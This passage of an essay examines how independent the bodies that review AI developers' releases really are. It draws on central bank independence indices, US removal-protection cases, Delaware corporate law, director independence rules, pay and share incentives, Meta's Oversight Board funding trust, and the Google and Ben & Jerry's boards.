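- Other posts: a ban on holding another government office scores 1, and no rule scores 0.

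Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, later adapted the index to regulators in Western Europe. He scored the head of the agency and the members of its board separately, and added items such as whether they could serve a second term.

The items make a good checklist for an escalation body, but the averages can mislead. A bank's board might appoint a governor for ten years and the rules might bar the governor from other office, while letting the government dismiss them at any time. The four scores would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, for a respectable average of 0.75, even though the long term would not protect the governor from dismissal. An outsider should look for the single rule that lets the chief executive get their way, and give no credit for good rules that it makes useless. The index also gives full marks for appointment by the bank's own board, which shows that it measures only independence,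 not whether anyone can correct a bad governor.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that greater legal independence of central banks went with lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing ones. Because a government can informally get a governor to resign before the legal term ends, they also measured how many times per year, on average, each country changed its governor. In Argentina, governors lasted about a year on average. In developing countries, more frequent changes went with higher inflation, although this may be partly because governments dismiss governors when inflation is high.

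The three researchers recognised that low turnover can mean either independence or submission, since a governor who always obeys may stay for decades. Cukierman and Webb later tried a more precise measure, how often a governor lost the job within six months of a political change. For AI developers, timing is probably more useful than a rate, because their review bodies are small and only a few years old. An outsider can list each departure with its date and whatever the body was disputing at the time. If two members leave in the month after they opposed a release, their departures deserve an explanation, even if the yearly average looks normal.

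### A removal rule that a president broke

Inspectors general look for fraud and waste inside American government agencies. President Donald Trump dismissed several in his first term and gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence, so Congress tightened the rules for removing them in 2022. According to Law & Crime, a president now has to give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The law doesn't limit what the reasons may be.

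On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed a large group of inspectors general, 17 according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. According to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they were dismissed in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off their access to their devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice.

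Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that the president had obviously broken the law, but refused to order their reinstatement. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she held that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, which the inspectors had to show to get the order. Even if they returned, the president could give notice and lawfully dismiss them a month later. He had already nominated successors at four of the eight agencies. The case was still open in July 2026, when Reyes set a timetable for the next round of motions.

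This rule could have given an inspector at most a month's delay and an explanation. In practice it gave neither, and eight months later a judge confirmed that it should have given both. A ruling that late would not help someone reviewing a release planned for the next week. It is therefore worth checking what a wrongly dismissed member gets back under any removal rule, how soon, and who does the job in the meantime.

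### A removal rule that a court struck down

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had stronger protection. Under the law that created it, a president could dismiss its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and gave no cause, according to the ABA Journal. A federal judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it while considering the case.

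On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that independent agencies go back to 1887. The president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will too.

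But on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the removal protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of what it called a "distinct historical tradition". Trump had dismissed one governor, Lisa Cook, and claimed to have cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Texas Standard reports that the vote was five to four and that Cook can stay in her job until the lower courts have finished.

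Courts are still deciding what protection lower-ranking officials have against dismissal. In August, CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported that a federal appeals court would hear the case of two dismissed immigration judges in the autumn, and that lawyers expected it to reach the Supreme Court.

On 26 October 2026 a district judge in New York ruled that the Justice Department had acted unlawfully when it dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, by email in July 2025. The law allows the removal of such prosecutors only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). But Comey had taken another job in December 2025, so the judge reinstated her only for the period before then, with back pay, and she did not return to her post (CBS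 News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*).

Of these officials, Cook has the most useful protection, because she can keep voting while the courts decide whether the president had cause to remove her. A company that wants its reviewers to be able to oppose the chief executive could adopt a similar rule, letting a member keep the seat until someone other than the chief executive has heard both sides.

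*Trump v. Slaughter* rests on the powers of the president, so it does not apply to companies. But it does weaken the model that Caputo recommended to AI developers in 2024. He named the FTC and the Federal Reserve as examples of agencies with enough insulation to pursue their missions, and the FTC's commissioners have now lost that insulation. The Court's argument for removal at will is also weaker in a company. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that removal keeps officials accountable to the president "and the President to the people", but the public does not elect a company's chief executive.

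The Congressional Research Service mentions that Congress might still protect agencies by requiring a supermajority for them to act. On commissions balanced by party, at least one member from the minority party would then have to agree. An AI developer could similarly require at least one member appointed by an outside institution to agree to a release. That protection doesn't depend on any one person keeping a seat, as long as the outside institution also chooses the replacement.

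### Removing directors in Delaware

Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many AI developers, normally lets holders of a majority of the votes remove any or all directors without cause. Unless the charter forbids it, they can do this in writing without a meeting, so a chief executive who holds a majority can remove the whole board in a day. A chief executive with few votes can't do this, and in an ordinary company with shareholders, directors can't remove one another either.

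The main exception is a staggered board, on which the directors form two or three groups and shareholders elect one group each year. Shareholders can remove these directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. On a board of nine in three groups, a hostile majority of shareholders can fill three seats at the first annual meeting and three more at the second. A narrower exception applies to companies that let shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate, and it helps a minority keep the director it elected. A third exception covers the directors elected by the class of shares that Anthropic's trust holds.

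In a 2015 case about VAALCO Energy, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a company without a staggered board or cumulative voting could not require shareholders to have cause to remove a director. An outsider who reads that a developer's directors can be removed only for cause should check whether the board is staggered.

The statute doesn't define cause. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the same court held that directors were entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It accepted a planned scheme of harassment against the president as cause, but not a wish to take control of the company. Under that standard, a director who opposes a release once is probably safe, but one who keeps opposing releases and writes the chief executive a letter about each might have to argue that this isn't harassment.

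The bylaws usually set the number of directors, and shareholders can amend the bylaws. Unless the charter prevents it, a majority shareholder can get around a staggered board by adding enough seats to change the board's majority and filling them.

A director's seat on a board committee is less secure than their seat on the board. A majority of the board can normally change a committee's membership at any time, without asking shareholders. A director who blocks a release could be removed from the safety committee by the next meeting, while staying on the board. A committee's independence therefore depends on who makes up the majority of the full board.

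A director who disputes a removal can ask the Court of Chancery for a quick ruling on who holds the seat. The court can restrict what the company does in the meantime, though a product release might count as ordinary business and go ahead. Advisory council members and safety staff have no such procedure, only whatever rights their contracts give them. Courts usually award money for a broken employment contract rather than order the employer to reinstate the person.

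## Checking members' pay, shareholdings and personal ties

A member whom the chief executive did not choose and cannot remove may still have reasons to side with the chief executive. The member may own shares that would lose value if the company delayed a release, or may not want to embarrass a friend. Rules on appointment and removal don't cover shareholdings or friendships, so an outsider has to check these for each member.

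### The ties to look for

- **Fees.** It matters who sets them and who can change them. The amount matters relative to the member's other income, since $200,000 a year is trivial to a billionaire but more than many professors earn.
- **Shares and options.** An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it becomes valuable if the share price rises.
- **A job in the company.** Employees depend on the chief executive for their salary and promotion, and often for shares that they will receive only if they stay.
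- **Business dealings.** The member's firm, university or charity may sell to the company or receive money from it. Dealings with the chief executive personally count as well, for example if the chief executive has invested in the member's start-up.
- **Family and friendship.** This includes old colleagues, former teachers and people who owe their careers to the chief executive.
- **Hope of future work.** A member may want a job or a consulting contract later. This leaves no record at the time, but an outsider can check where former members went.
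- **The body's own budget and staff.** Unpaid members with no ties at all still can't do much if the chief executive decides whether they can hire a lawyer or a technical expert.

Listed American companies have to publish their directors' pay and shareholdings every year. Private companies generally don't, so an outsider may have to ask the members themselves. To work out how close the chief executive is to a majority, the outsider can then count members with a strong tie as the chief executive's supporters. Some of them will vote against the chief executive anyway, but it is safer to assume they won't.

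### What the stock exchanges and federal law require

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most directors of a listed company to be independent, but exempt companies in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes. The board decides whether a director's relationships rule out independence, but the exchanges also set fixed limits that no board can waive. For example, a director who worked for the company in the past three years does not count as independent.

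Federal law is stricter about the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and auditors. Rule 10A-3, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required, requires every member to be independent, even at companies that one shareholder controls.

| Rule | Payments to the member, apart from board fees | Business with the member's firm | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
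| New York Stock Exchange | Up to $120,000 in any 12 months | Up to $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater | Past three years |
| Nasdaq | Up to $120,000 in any 12 months | Up to $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater | Past three years |
| Rule 10A-3 | None | No fees for legal, consulting or financial advice, but ordinary trade is allowed | While on the committee |

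These limits allow large financial ties. Suppose a director of an AI developer works for a cloud computing firm with $10 billion in revenue. Under the New York rule, the two companies can do $200 million of business a year before the director fails the test. None of the three rules limits board fees.

The rules also allow very large shareholdings. Both exchanges hold that owning shares, even many of them, doesn't by itself prevent a director from being independent. Rule 10A-3 excludes people who control the company, but it treats a member who is not an executive and owns no more than 10% of the voting shares as not controlling it. At a company worth $500 billion, that holding could be worth $50 billion. This makes sense for the rules' original purpose of protecting shareholders from managers who enrich themselves or falsify the accounts. A large shareholder has strong reason to stop such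 managers, but much less reason to stop a release that is profitable for shareholders and dangerous for everyone else.

The fixed limits don't cover friendship. A board can decide that a friendship disqualifies a director, but the directors would be judging a colleague, probably with the chief executive in the room. The limits concern dealings with the company, so a director whose start-up depends on the chief executive's private money could meet them.

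Under Rule 10A-3, the audit committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company has to pay whatever the committee considers appropriate. This would be worth copying, because a safety committee with the same right could commission its own tests of a model without first asking the chief executive for the money.

### How Delaware courts treat friends and colleagues

Delaware judges have sometimes considered more than financial ties when assessing directors' independence. *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) concerned claims that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, and three other directors had sold shares on inside information. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. They recommended dropping the case.

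Neither professor depended on Oracle or Ellison for a living. But one of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators, and another was an alumnus who had given the university millions. Ellison had donated to Stanford too and was considering giving much more. Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, held that the two professors had not proved their independence, and he refused to end the case. He didn't accuse either of them of bad faith. He reasoned that people care about their colleagues and institutions as well as their income, and that it is hard to accuse someone of fraud and then keep meeting them at work.

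The committee in the Oracle case had to prove its independence, whereas in the Martha Stewart case the burden of proof was on the shareholder. Who has the burden of proof may therefore matter as much as the friendship. Someone assessing a safety body can follow the Oracle case and ask the company to show that its reviewers are independent.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, in which three people died. A shareholder wanted to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and others, and the case depended partly on a director, W. J. Rankin. Rankin had started as an assistant to Kruse's father and risen to chief financial officer, and Kruse's family had helped raise money for a college building named after Rankin. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these facts were enough, at that early stage, to doubt that he could fairly decide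 whether to sue Kruse.

The lower court had considered Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted to stop Kruse from being both chief executive and chairman. The Supreme Court wasn't persuaded, because voting to split the two jobs is much easier than voting to sue Kruse. Similarly, a company may point to a safety reviewer who once disagreed with the chief executive about the wording of a policy, but an outsider can learn little from that about whether the reviewer would block a major release.

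In March 2025 Delaware changed its law to make such challenges harder at listed companies. Courts now presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence rules and the director is not a party to the transaction. A challenger can overcome that presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Nomination by someone with an interest in the matter is not, by itself, evidence against the director.

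Courts can still consider a friendship, but the challenger has to know about it in detail, usually before getting access to the company's internal documents. A director can now gain a presumption of independence in court by passing the exchange tests, a use their authors may not have intended. Those tests have fixed limits that leave out friendship. The presumption doesn't apply to private companies, so it would not have covered Blue Bell and doesn't cover private AI developers. But some developers may list their shares, and a court's finding of independence may then rest largely on what the board decided about its own members.

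### How much friendship matters

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tested whether these informal ties affect how boards behave. They studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 and collected the backgrounds of directors and chief executives by hand. They classed a director as socially dependent on the chief executive if at least two of these were true:

- both had served in the military;
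- both had attended the same university and were born no more than three years apart;
- both came from the same region of the United States, or the same foreign country;
- both had studied the same subject;
- both worked mainly in the same industry;
- both had close ties to the same third director.

Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards they studied had an independent majority by the usual standard, which covers only financial and family ties. Only 62% did when directors also had to be socially independent of the chief executive. Nearly three in ten of the boards that passed the usual test therefore failed the wider one. At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors were independent by the usual standard, but only five of those ten were also socially independent. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university, and had given the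 chief executive's son a job.

The chief executives in the study received $12.8 million a year on average. Whether a board was independent in the usual sense made no clear difference to their pay, but boards that were also socially independent paid about $3.3 million less. Pay under socially independent boards also followed the company's performance more closely.

Companies that paid their chief executives more because of social ties had slightly lower profits over the next three years. This makes an innocent explanation that Hwang and Kim considered less likely, namely that complex companies might need both a highly paid chief executive and a friendlier board to advise them. If that were the reason for the extra pay, it should not predict worse results.

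The evidence on dismissals is less convincing. The published abstract reports that dismissals were more closely tied to poor performance when boards were socially independent, but in an earlier draft the difference was small enough that it could easily have been due to chance. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, later found that chief executives were less likely to be forced out if they had friends on the board or were connected to directors only through a mutual friend. Only the indirect connections were associated with higher pay. The researchers suggest that directors whose friendship with the chief executive is easy to see avoid awarding generous pay because it might cause outrage. If that is right, publishing members' ties could improve their behaviour somewhat, even if the ties remain.

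Hwang and Kim's measure is crude. It counts two economists from New England as tied even if they dislike each other, and it misses close friendships between people with different backgrounds. It would also work badly for AI safety, because a chief executive who studied computer science and works in AI shares two traits with most of the people qualified to review a model, so nearly every expert would fail. It is more useful to look for evidence of an actual relationship, such as years in the same team, joint investments or the chief executive's help with a member's career. A body could also combine experts who know the chief executive with members from fields such as aviation safety or public health who don't.

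### When a delay costs a member money

Suppose a member of a safety committee receives a fixed fee of $200,000 a year and owns $10 million of the company's shares. If the committee voted to delay a release and the share price fell 10% as a result, the member would lose $1 million, five times the yearly fee. Even a 2% fall would cost the member a full year's fee.

A member who owns shares in the company has a financial reason to prefer one outcome, even if their fee is the same whichever way they vote. The exchange rules would still allow the company to call this member independent.

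The main argument for letting members own shares is that they then have a reason to care whether the company survives. A model that causes a catastrophe could bankrupt its developer, and a member with $10 million at stake would want to prevent that. This is true, but it only helps if the danger to the company is large compared with the cost of delay. Let *p* be the probability that an immediate release ruins the company and makes the shares worthless, and let *d* be the fraction by which a delay cuts the share price. Suppose also that a delay removes the danger. On average, the member's shares are then worth:

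- (1 − *p*) × $10 million after an immediate release;
- (1 − *d*) × $10 million after a delay.

Releasing a model is better for a member's shares whenever the chance that it destroys the company is smaller than the percentage by which delay would cut the share price. If delay would cut the price by 10%, a member who cared only about the shares would vote to release a model with a 9% chance of destroying the company. Owning more shares doesn't change this comparison, but it increases the amount of money the member would give up by voting for delay.

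The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If a release might kill people but the company would probably survive the lawsuits, the shares give the member almost no reason to object. Options can be worse than shares, because an option to buy at today's price may be worth nothing if the price is 10% lower when the option expires, and the holder would lose no more if the company collapsed.

A company can reduce the problem by making members keep their shares for several years. If the price recovers once the delayed model is released, *d* is close to zero for members who can't sell before then, and owning shares may even give them a reason to favour caution. But a fixed fee with no shares is simpler and requires no assumptions about the market. Critics could fairly object that members paid this way have no reason to care about the losses from delay and may block too much. However, the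 chief executive and most of the board already have strong reasons to argue for speed, and the committee exists to involve someone who doesn't have those reasons. The same question arises for anyone with a financial interest in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Meta's Oversight Board and its trust

Meta's Oversight Board shows how a company can pay a body without letting management control each payment. The board reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, though its broader recommendations don't. Its funding arrangement could also work for a body that decides whether AI models are safe to release, which the board does not do.

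Meta, then called Facebook, set up a trust in 2019 to fund its Oversight Board. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the company initially committed $130 million. The trust runs the payroll, reviews the board's annual budget, and formally appoints and removes members, so a manager at Meta who dislikes a ruling can't cut the pay of the people who made it. Under the trust agreement, Meta can't take back its contributions, and the Oversight Board says the trust can use the money only for its stated purpose.

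The Oversight Board was never completely separate from Facebook. The company ran the search for the first trustees. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), it gave up its authority over the trust except for certain key provisions and exceptional circumstances. The trustees need the company's consent to amend the agreement. Changing the board's charter requires the consent of both the company and a majority of the board's members, which also protects the members by preventing the company from rewriting the charter alone.

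The larger gap is in future funding. Under the version of the agreement attached to the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), nobody has to add funds, apart from narrow exceptions in the clauses on indemnity and the corporate trustee's finances. Once the trust has spent what it holds, the board depends on Meta choosing to pay again.

MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists a further $150 million from Meta in 2022 and a commitment in 2024 of at least $30 million a year for three years. But in April 2026 unnamed sources told the technology newsletter Platformer that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year and had signalled more cuts in 2027 and 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* also reports that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028, and that staff were expecting another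 round of layoffs.

On 28 May the board announced new money from Meta that would secure its operations through 2028. The amount was $13 million, less than half the minimum yearly funding promised in 2024 (CNA, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*). In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Paolo Carozza, one of the board's chairs, thanked Meta and praised its "leadership" in supporting an independent body. He may well have meant it, but it would have been hard for him to write anything else.

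The timing of the cuts alone doesn't show whether Meta was punishing the board for its criticism. In April 2025 the board sharply criticised Meta for hastily ending its American fact-checking programme, and the cuts came the next year. But Platformer attributes them to changing priorities and budget pressure, as Meta spends heavily on AI infrastructure, and Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) points out that Meta had also been dismantling much of its other content moderation.

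The board also kept criticising Meta after it got the money. On 20 October 2026 its chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of an Instagram account linked to "No Kings", an American protest movement, and of content about the Brazilian election. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical faults. So financial dependence hasn't silenced the board, but outsiders can't know whether it would have been harsher with secure funding.

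Meta can also weaken the board without cutting its funding. Platformer's sources said Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to it. A well-funded board with few important cases to decide would be independent but not very useful.

The trust could set up a new entity that does similar work for other platforms. The 2023 amendment made this easier by widening the trust's purpose from Facebook's own services to "one or more online platforms". Having several paying companies would make the board less dependent on any one of them, although each could still leave if it disliked the rulings.

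If a review body depends on an AI developer for its budget each year, its members may have to judge the company's most important releases while asking it for another year's money. The developer could avoid this by paying enough into a trust at the start to fund the body from investment income. At a yearly return of 4% after inflation, a body that costs $30 million a year needs a trust of $750 million, and a small committee that costs $2 million a year needs $50 million. A cheaper option is to pay for each member's whole term in advance and settle the next period's funding well before the money runs out.

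### Mathematicians who work unpaid

A body can also avoid the problem of pay by accepting none. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. They announced the group on 21 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an external advisory board. Those mathematicians agreed with OpenAI to create an independent group instead and invited the others, so OpenAI did not choose all the members. The group can presumably decide who joins next.

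In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer, one of the group's members, wrote that members receive no money and that nobody else takes part in their conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, provides their technical, legal and communications support. They have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. The group publishes its recommendations, so outsiders can compare them with what OpenAI does.

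The group does better than most company committees on pay, staff and personal freedom. But unpaid members have other jobs and may have little time for difficult questions. They may also value early access to remarkable results, which the group could lose by being unfriendly. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release results that only OpenAI had. The members have little to review before publication unless OpenAI shares those results.

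OpenAI can also ignore the advice, as Hairer acknowledges. When it released a large set of results on 6 October, it said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's recommendations. It published them in a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents, and said it was still exploring community-run alternatives that would meet the group's guidelines. The mathematicians seem to have influenced the release without getting everything they asked for.

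OpenAI's advisory group advises on how companies should present mathematical results, give credit for them and share them with other researchers. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, it will not advise OpenAI on how fast to advance its internal mathematical research. It also does not review safety decisions, so safety staff who objected to the release of the model that produced the proofs would have to take their objection elsewhere.

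## Checking who can rewrite the body's mandate or abolish it

A review body cannot check a chief executive who can abolish it or rewrite its mandate to exclude the disputed decision, even if its members have secure seats and no ties to the chief executive. How easily the chief executive can do either depends mainly on what kind of document created the body.

### Eight legal bases, from weakest to strongest

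The table is for a company incorporated in Delaware. The certificate of incorporation is the charter that the company files with the state. The bylaws are the company's internal rules.

| Legal basis | Who can change it | Notice | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's announcement | The chief executive alone | None | Normally nobody |
| Company policy | Management, or the board if the policy says so | None, unless a law requires it | Normally nobody, though a regulator may if a law makes the policy compulsory |
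| Board resolution | A majority of the directors at a valid meeting | To directors only | Shareholders, if directors breached their duties |
| Bylaws | A majority of shareholder votes, and usually the board too | To whoever votes | Shareholders |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, sometimes with a separate vote by one class of shares | At least 10 days before a shareholder meeting, or none if a majority consents in writing | Shareholders |
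| Trust deed or contract with an outside party | Both sides, unless the terms let one act alone | Whatever the terms require | The parties, and anyone else the terms entitle |
| Agreement with a public authority | The company and the authority | Depends on the agreement | The authority |
| Statute | The legislature | A public bill | Usually a regulator, sometimes others |

A company policy is slightly stronger in California than the table suggests. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Outsiders therefore learn of the change, but they cannot vote on it and may learn of it after the release.

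Under the Delaware Code, a minority of a board can pass a resolution. A majority of the directors normally makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can therefore hold a meeting and three of them can pass a resolution. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the board, in which case two directors are enough.

Bylaws often add little protection, because most certificates of incorporation let directors amend the bylaws without shareholder approval. The certificate itself is harder to change, but a chief executive who controls the board and holds most of the votes can still change it. The certificate protects the body much better if such a change also needs the consent of an outsider who holds a special class of shares.

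A contract protects a body's mandate only if the other party is willing to enforce it, and the contract itself may allow the mandate to be ended. For example, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can end its trust. A public authority can agree to relax its terms with a company, as California's attorney general could with OpenAI. A statute is the hardest to undo, but a court can still strike it down, as in the Federal Trade Commission case.

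An outsider should look for the most easily changed document that the body's powers depend on. Suppose a company's charter requires a safety committee, and a board resolution lists what the committee may decide. The company can truthfully say that its charter protects the committee, even though three directors on a board of nine could vote to remove all of the committee's powers.

### How a board dissolves its own committee

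A board committee gets its authority from a board resolution or the bylaws. If the authority came from a resolution, the board can normally revoke it with another, although Delaware's statute on board committees doesn't mention dissolving them.

Other states' laws are more explicit about the board's power over its committees. In California, committees "serve at the pleasure of the board" (Public.Law's *CA Corp Code Section 311*). In Texas, the board can remove a committee member if it decides that removal is in the company's best interests, and appointment to a committee creates no contract rights (Public.Law's *Section 21.416 — Committees of Board of Directors*). Some companies also write this power into their own documents. A sample clause on Law Insider, a contract database, lets the board of Lazard, an investment bank, "dissolve any such committee".

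Suppose a nine-member board has a safety committee of four directors, and the committee blocks a release. The other five directors can dissolve the committee at the next board meeting, even if all four members vote against dissolving it. The five don't have to give the public a reason, and the decision on the release goes back to the full board, where they have a majority.

This rule makes sense because the whole board is legally responsible for the company, and directors who have to answer for a committee's mistakes need some way to correct them. Texas law states expressly that delegating work to a committee doesn't relieve directors of their responsibility. But the rule also means that a committee's veto over the chief executive lasts only as long as most of the board wants it to.

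A Delaware company can protect the committee further through its certificate of incorporation. The certificate can require the committee to exist and state its powers, so that removing either takes a shareholder vote. It can also give some directors more votes than others. If each of the four committee members had two votes on any proposal to dissolve the committee or change its powers, they could outvote the other five directors eight to five.

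### Quieter ways to the same end

Dissolving a safety committee in the middle of a dispute would attract attention. A company can get much the same result in less obvious ways, most of which leave some trace:

- It can narrow the mandate, for instance from "all model releases" to "releases of new models", so that an upgrade to an existing model no longer needs review. Comparing dated copies of the policy or committee charter will show this, and web archives often keep the old ones.
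- It can give the decision to a new body. The announcement of a new council may not mention the old one, so it helps to check who approved the most recent release.
- It can leave seats empty. An outsider can compare the published list of members with the number of seats in the charter.
- It can stop calling meetings. Many listed companies publish how often each board committee met during the year. At a private company, an outsider has to ask the members.
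- It can send a substitute. A Delaware board may name alternates who sit in for absent or disqualified committee members, and only the minutes will show who voted.
- It can merge the body's staff into a product team, whose manager wants the product to ship. Job advertisements, internal announcements and a run of departures are the usual signs.
- It can change who is eligible to serve. A listed American company normally has to report a change to its bylaws within four business days.

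These signs are not always conclusive, as the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team shows. Most of these changes have innocent explanations, since companies reorganise constantly and good members are hard to find. Timing helps distinguish innocent changes from suspicious ones, since a narrower mandate is more suspicious a month after the body opposed a release than a year before.

A company could remove much of the suspicion around changes to the body's mandate, membership rules or staff by promising that none will affect a dispute that has already begun. The promise would need a strong legal basis, or the company could withdraw it.

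### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. The council had eight members, including a philosopher, a former American diplomat and the head of a drone company. Google planned four meetings that year.

One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement and before the council had met, Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council because it couldn't work as intended.

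Google created the council by announcement and ended it the same way. It didn't need anyone else's vote or consent, and the members had no apparent right to challenge the decision. The council never had the chance to oppose anything, and the pressure to end it came largely from staff, so this isn't evidence that Google abolishes bodies that oppose it. But if the members had later objected to one of Google's products, management could have dissolved the council just as easily.

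### The independent board of Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, had far stronger protection on paper. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement and related documents set up an independent board to preserve its social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard researcher Idan Reiter, describes how this arrangement worked.

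The Ben & Jerry's board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors and chair. They could be removed only at the request of a majority of the independent directors. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that most of its members reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept authority over everything else, including finances, operations and the choice of chief executive.

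For two decades Unilever and the board settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, according to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the board objected that the closure would be inconsistent with the mission.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger. The board had made the decision over Unilever's objections. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. The board sued Unilever, settled that December, and sued again in November 2024, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked its public statements and threatened to dismantle it. Unilever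 denied the claims.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Around the same time, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, and to require directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The term limit removed chair Anuradha Mittal and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the code, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the other new directors.

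The original rule protected directors from removal, but Magnum changed the conditions for serving, so it didn't need to use the removal procedure. The parties still dispute whether it was entitled to do this. The former directors describe a purge, while the companies call it a lawful application of the governance rules (BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that the company funds, joined the lawsuit in March 2026 and said that Magnum had stopped its funding. Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*).

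On 21 August 2026, federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The agreement listed all of the board's powers, and suing for the company was not among them. He allowed the former directors to challenge the new eligibility rules, and he also let claims about unpaid money from the 2022 settlement proceed.

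Three new independent directors had joined Ben & Jerry's board by the end of August, according to *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). In October the founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, were exploring a deal to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum said that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale (*Ben & Jerry’s founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*, Mint).

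The ruling matters for any safety body that relies on a contract. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against breaches, but the owner appointed its chief executive, and the directors who wanted to enforce the agreement had no right to sue in the company's name. A safety body needs a written right to sue in its own name, money for lawyers, and a rule that nobody can change its members' eligibility without its consent.

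### Fried and Reiter's argument against insulated guardians

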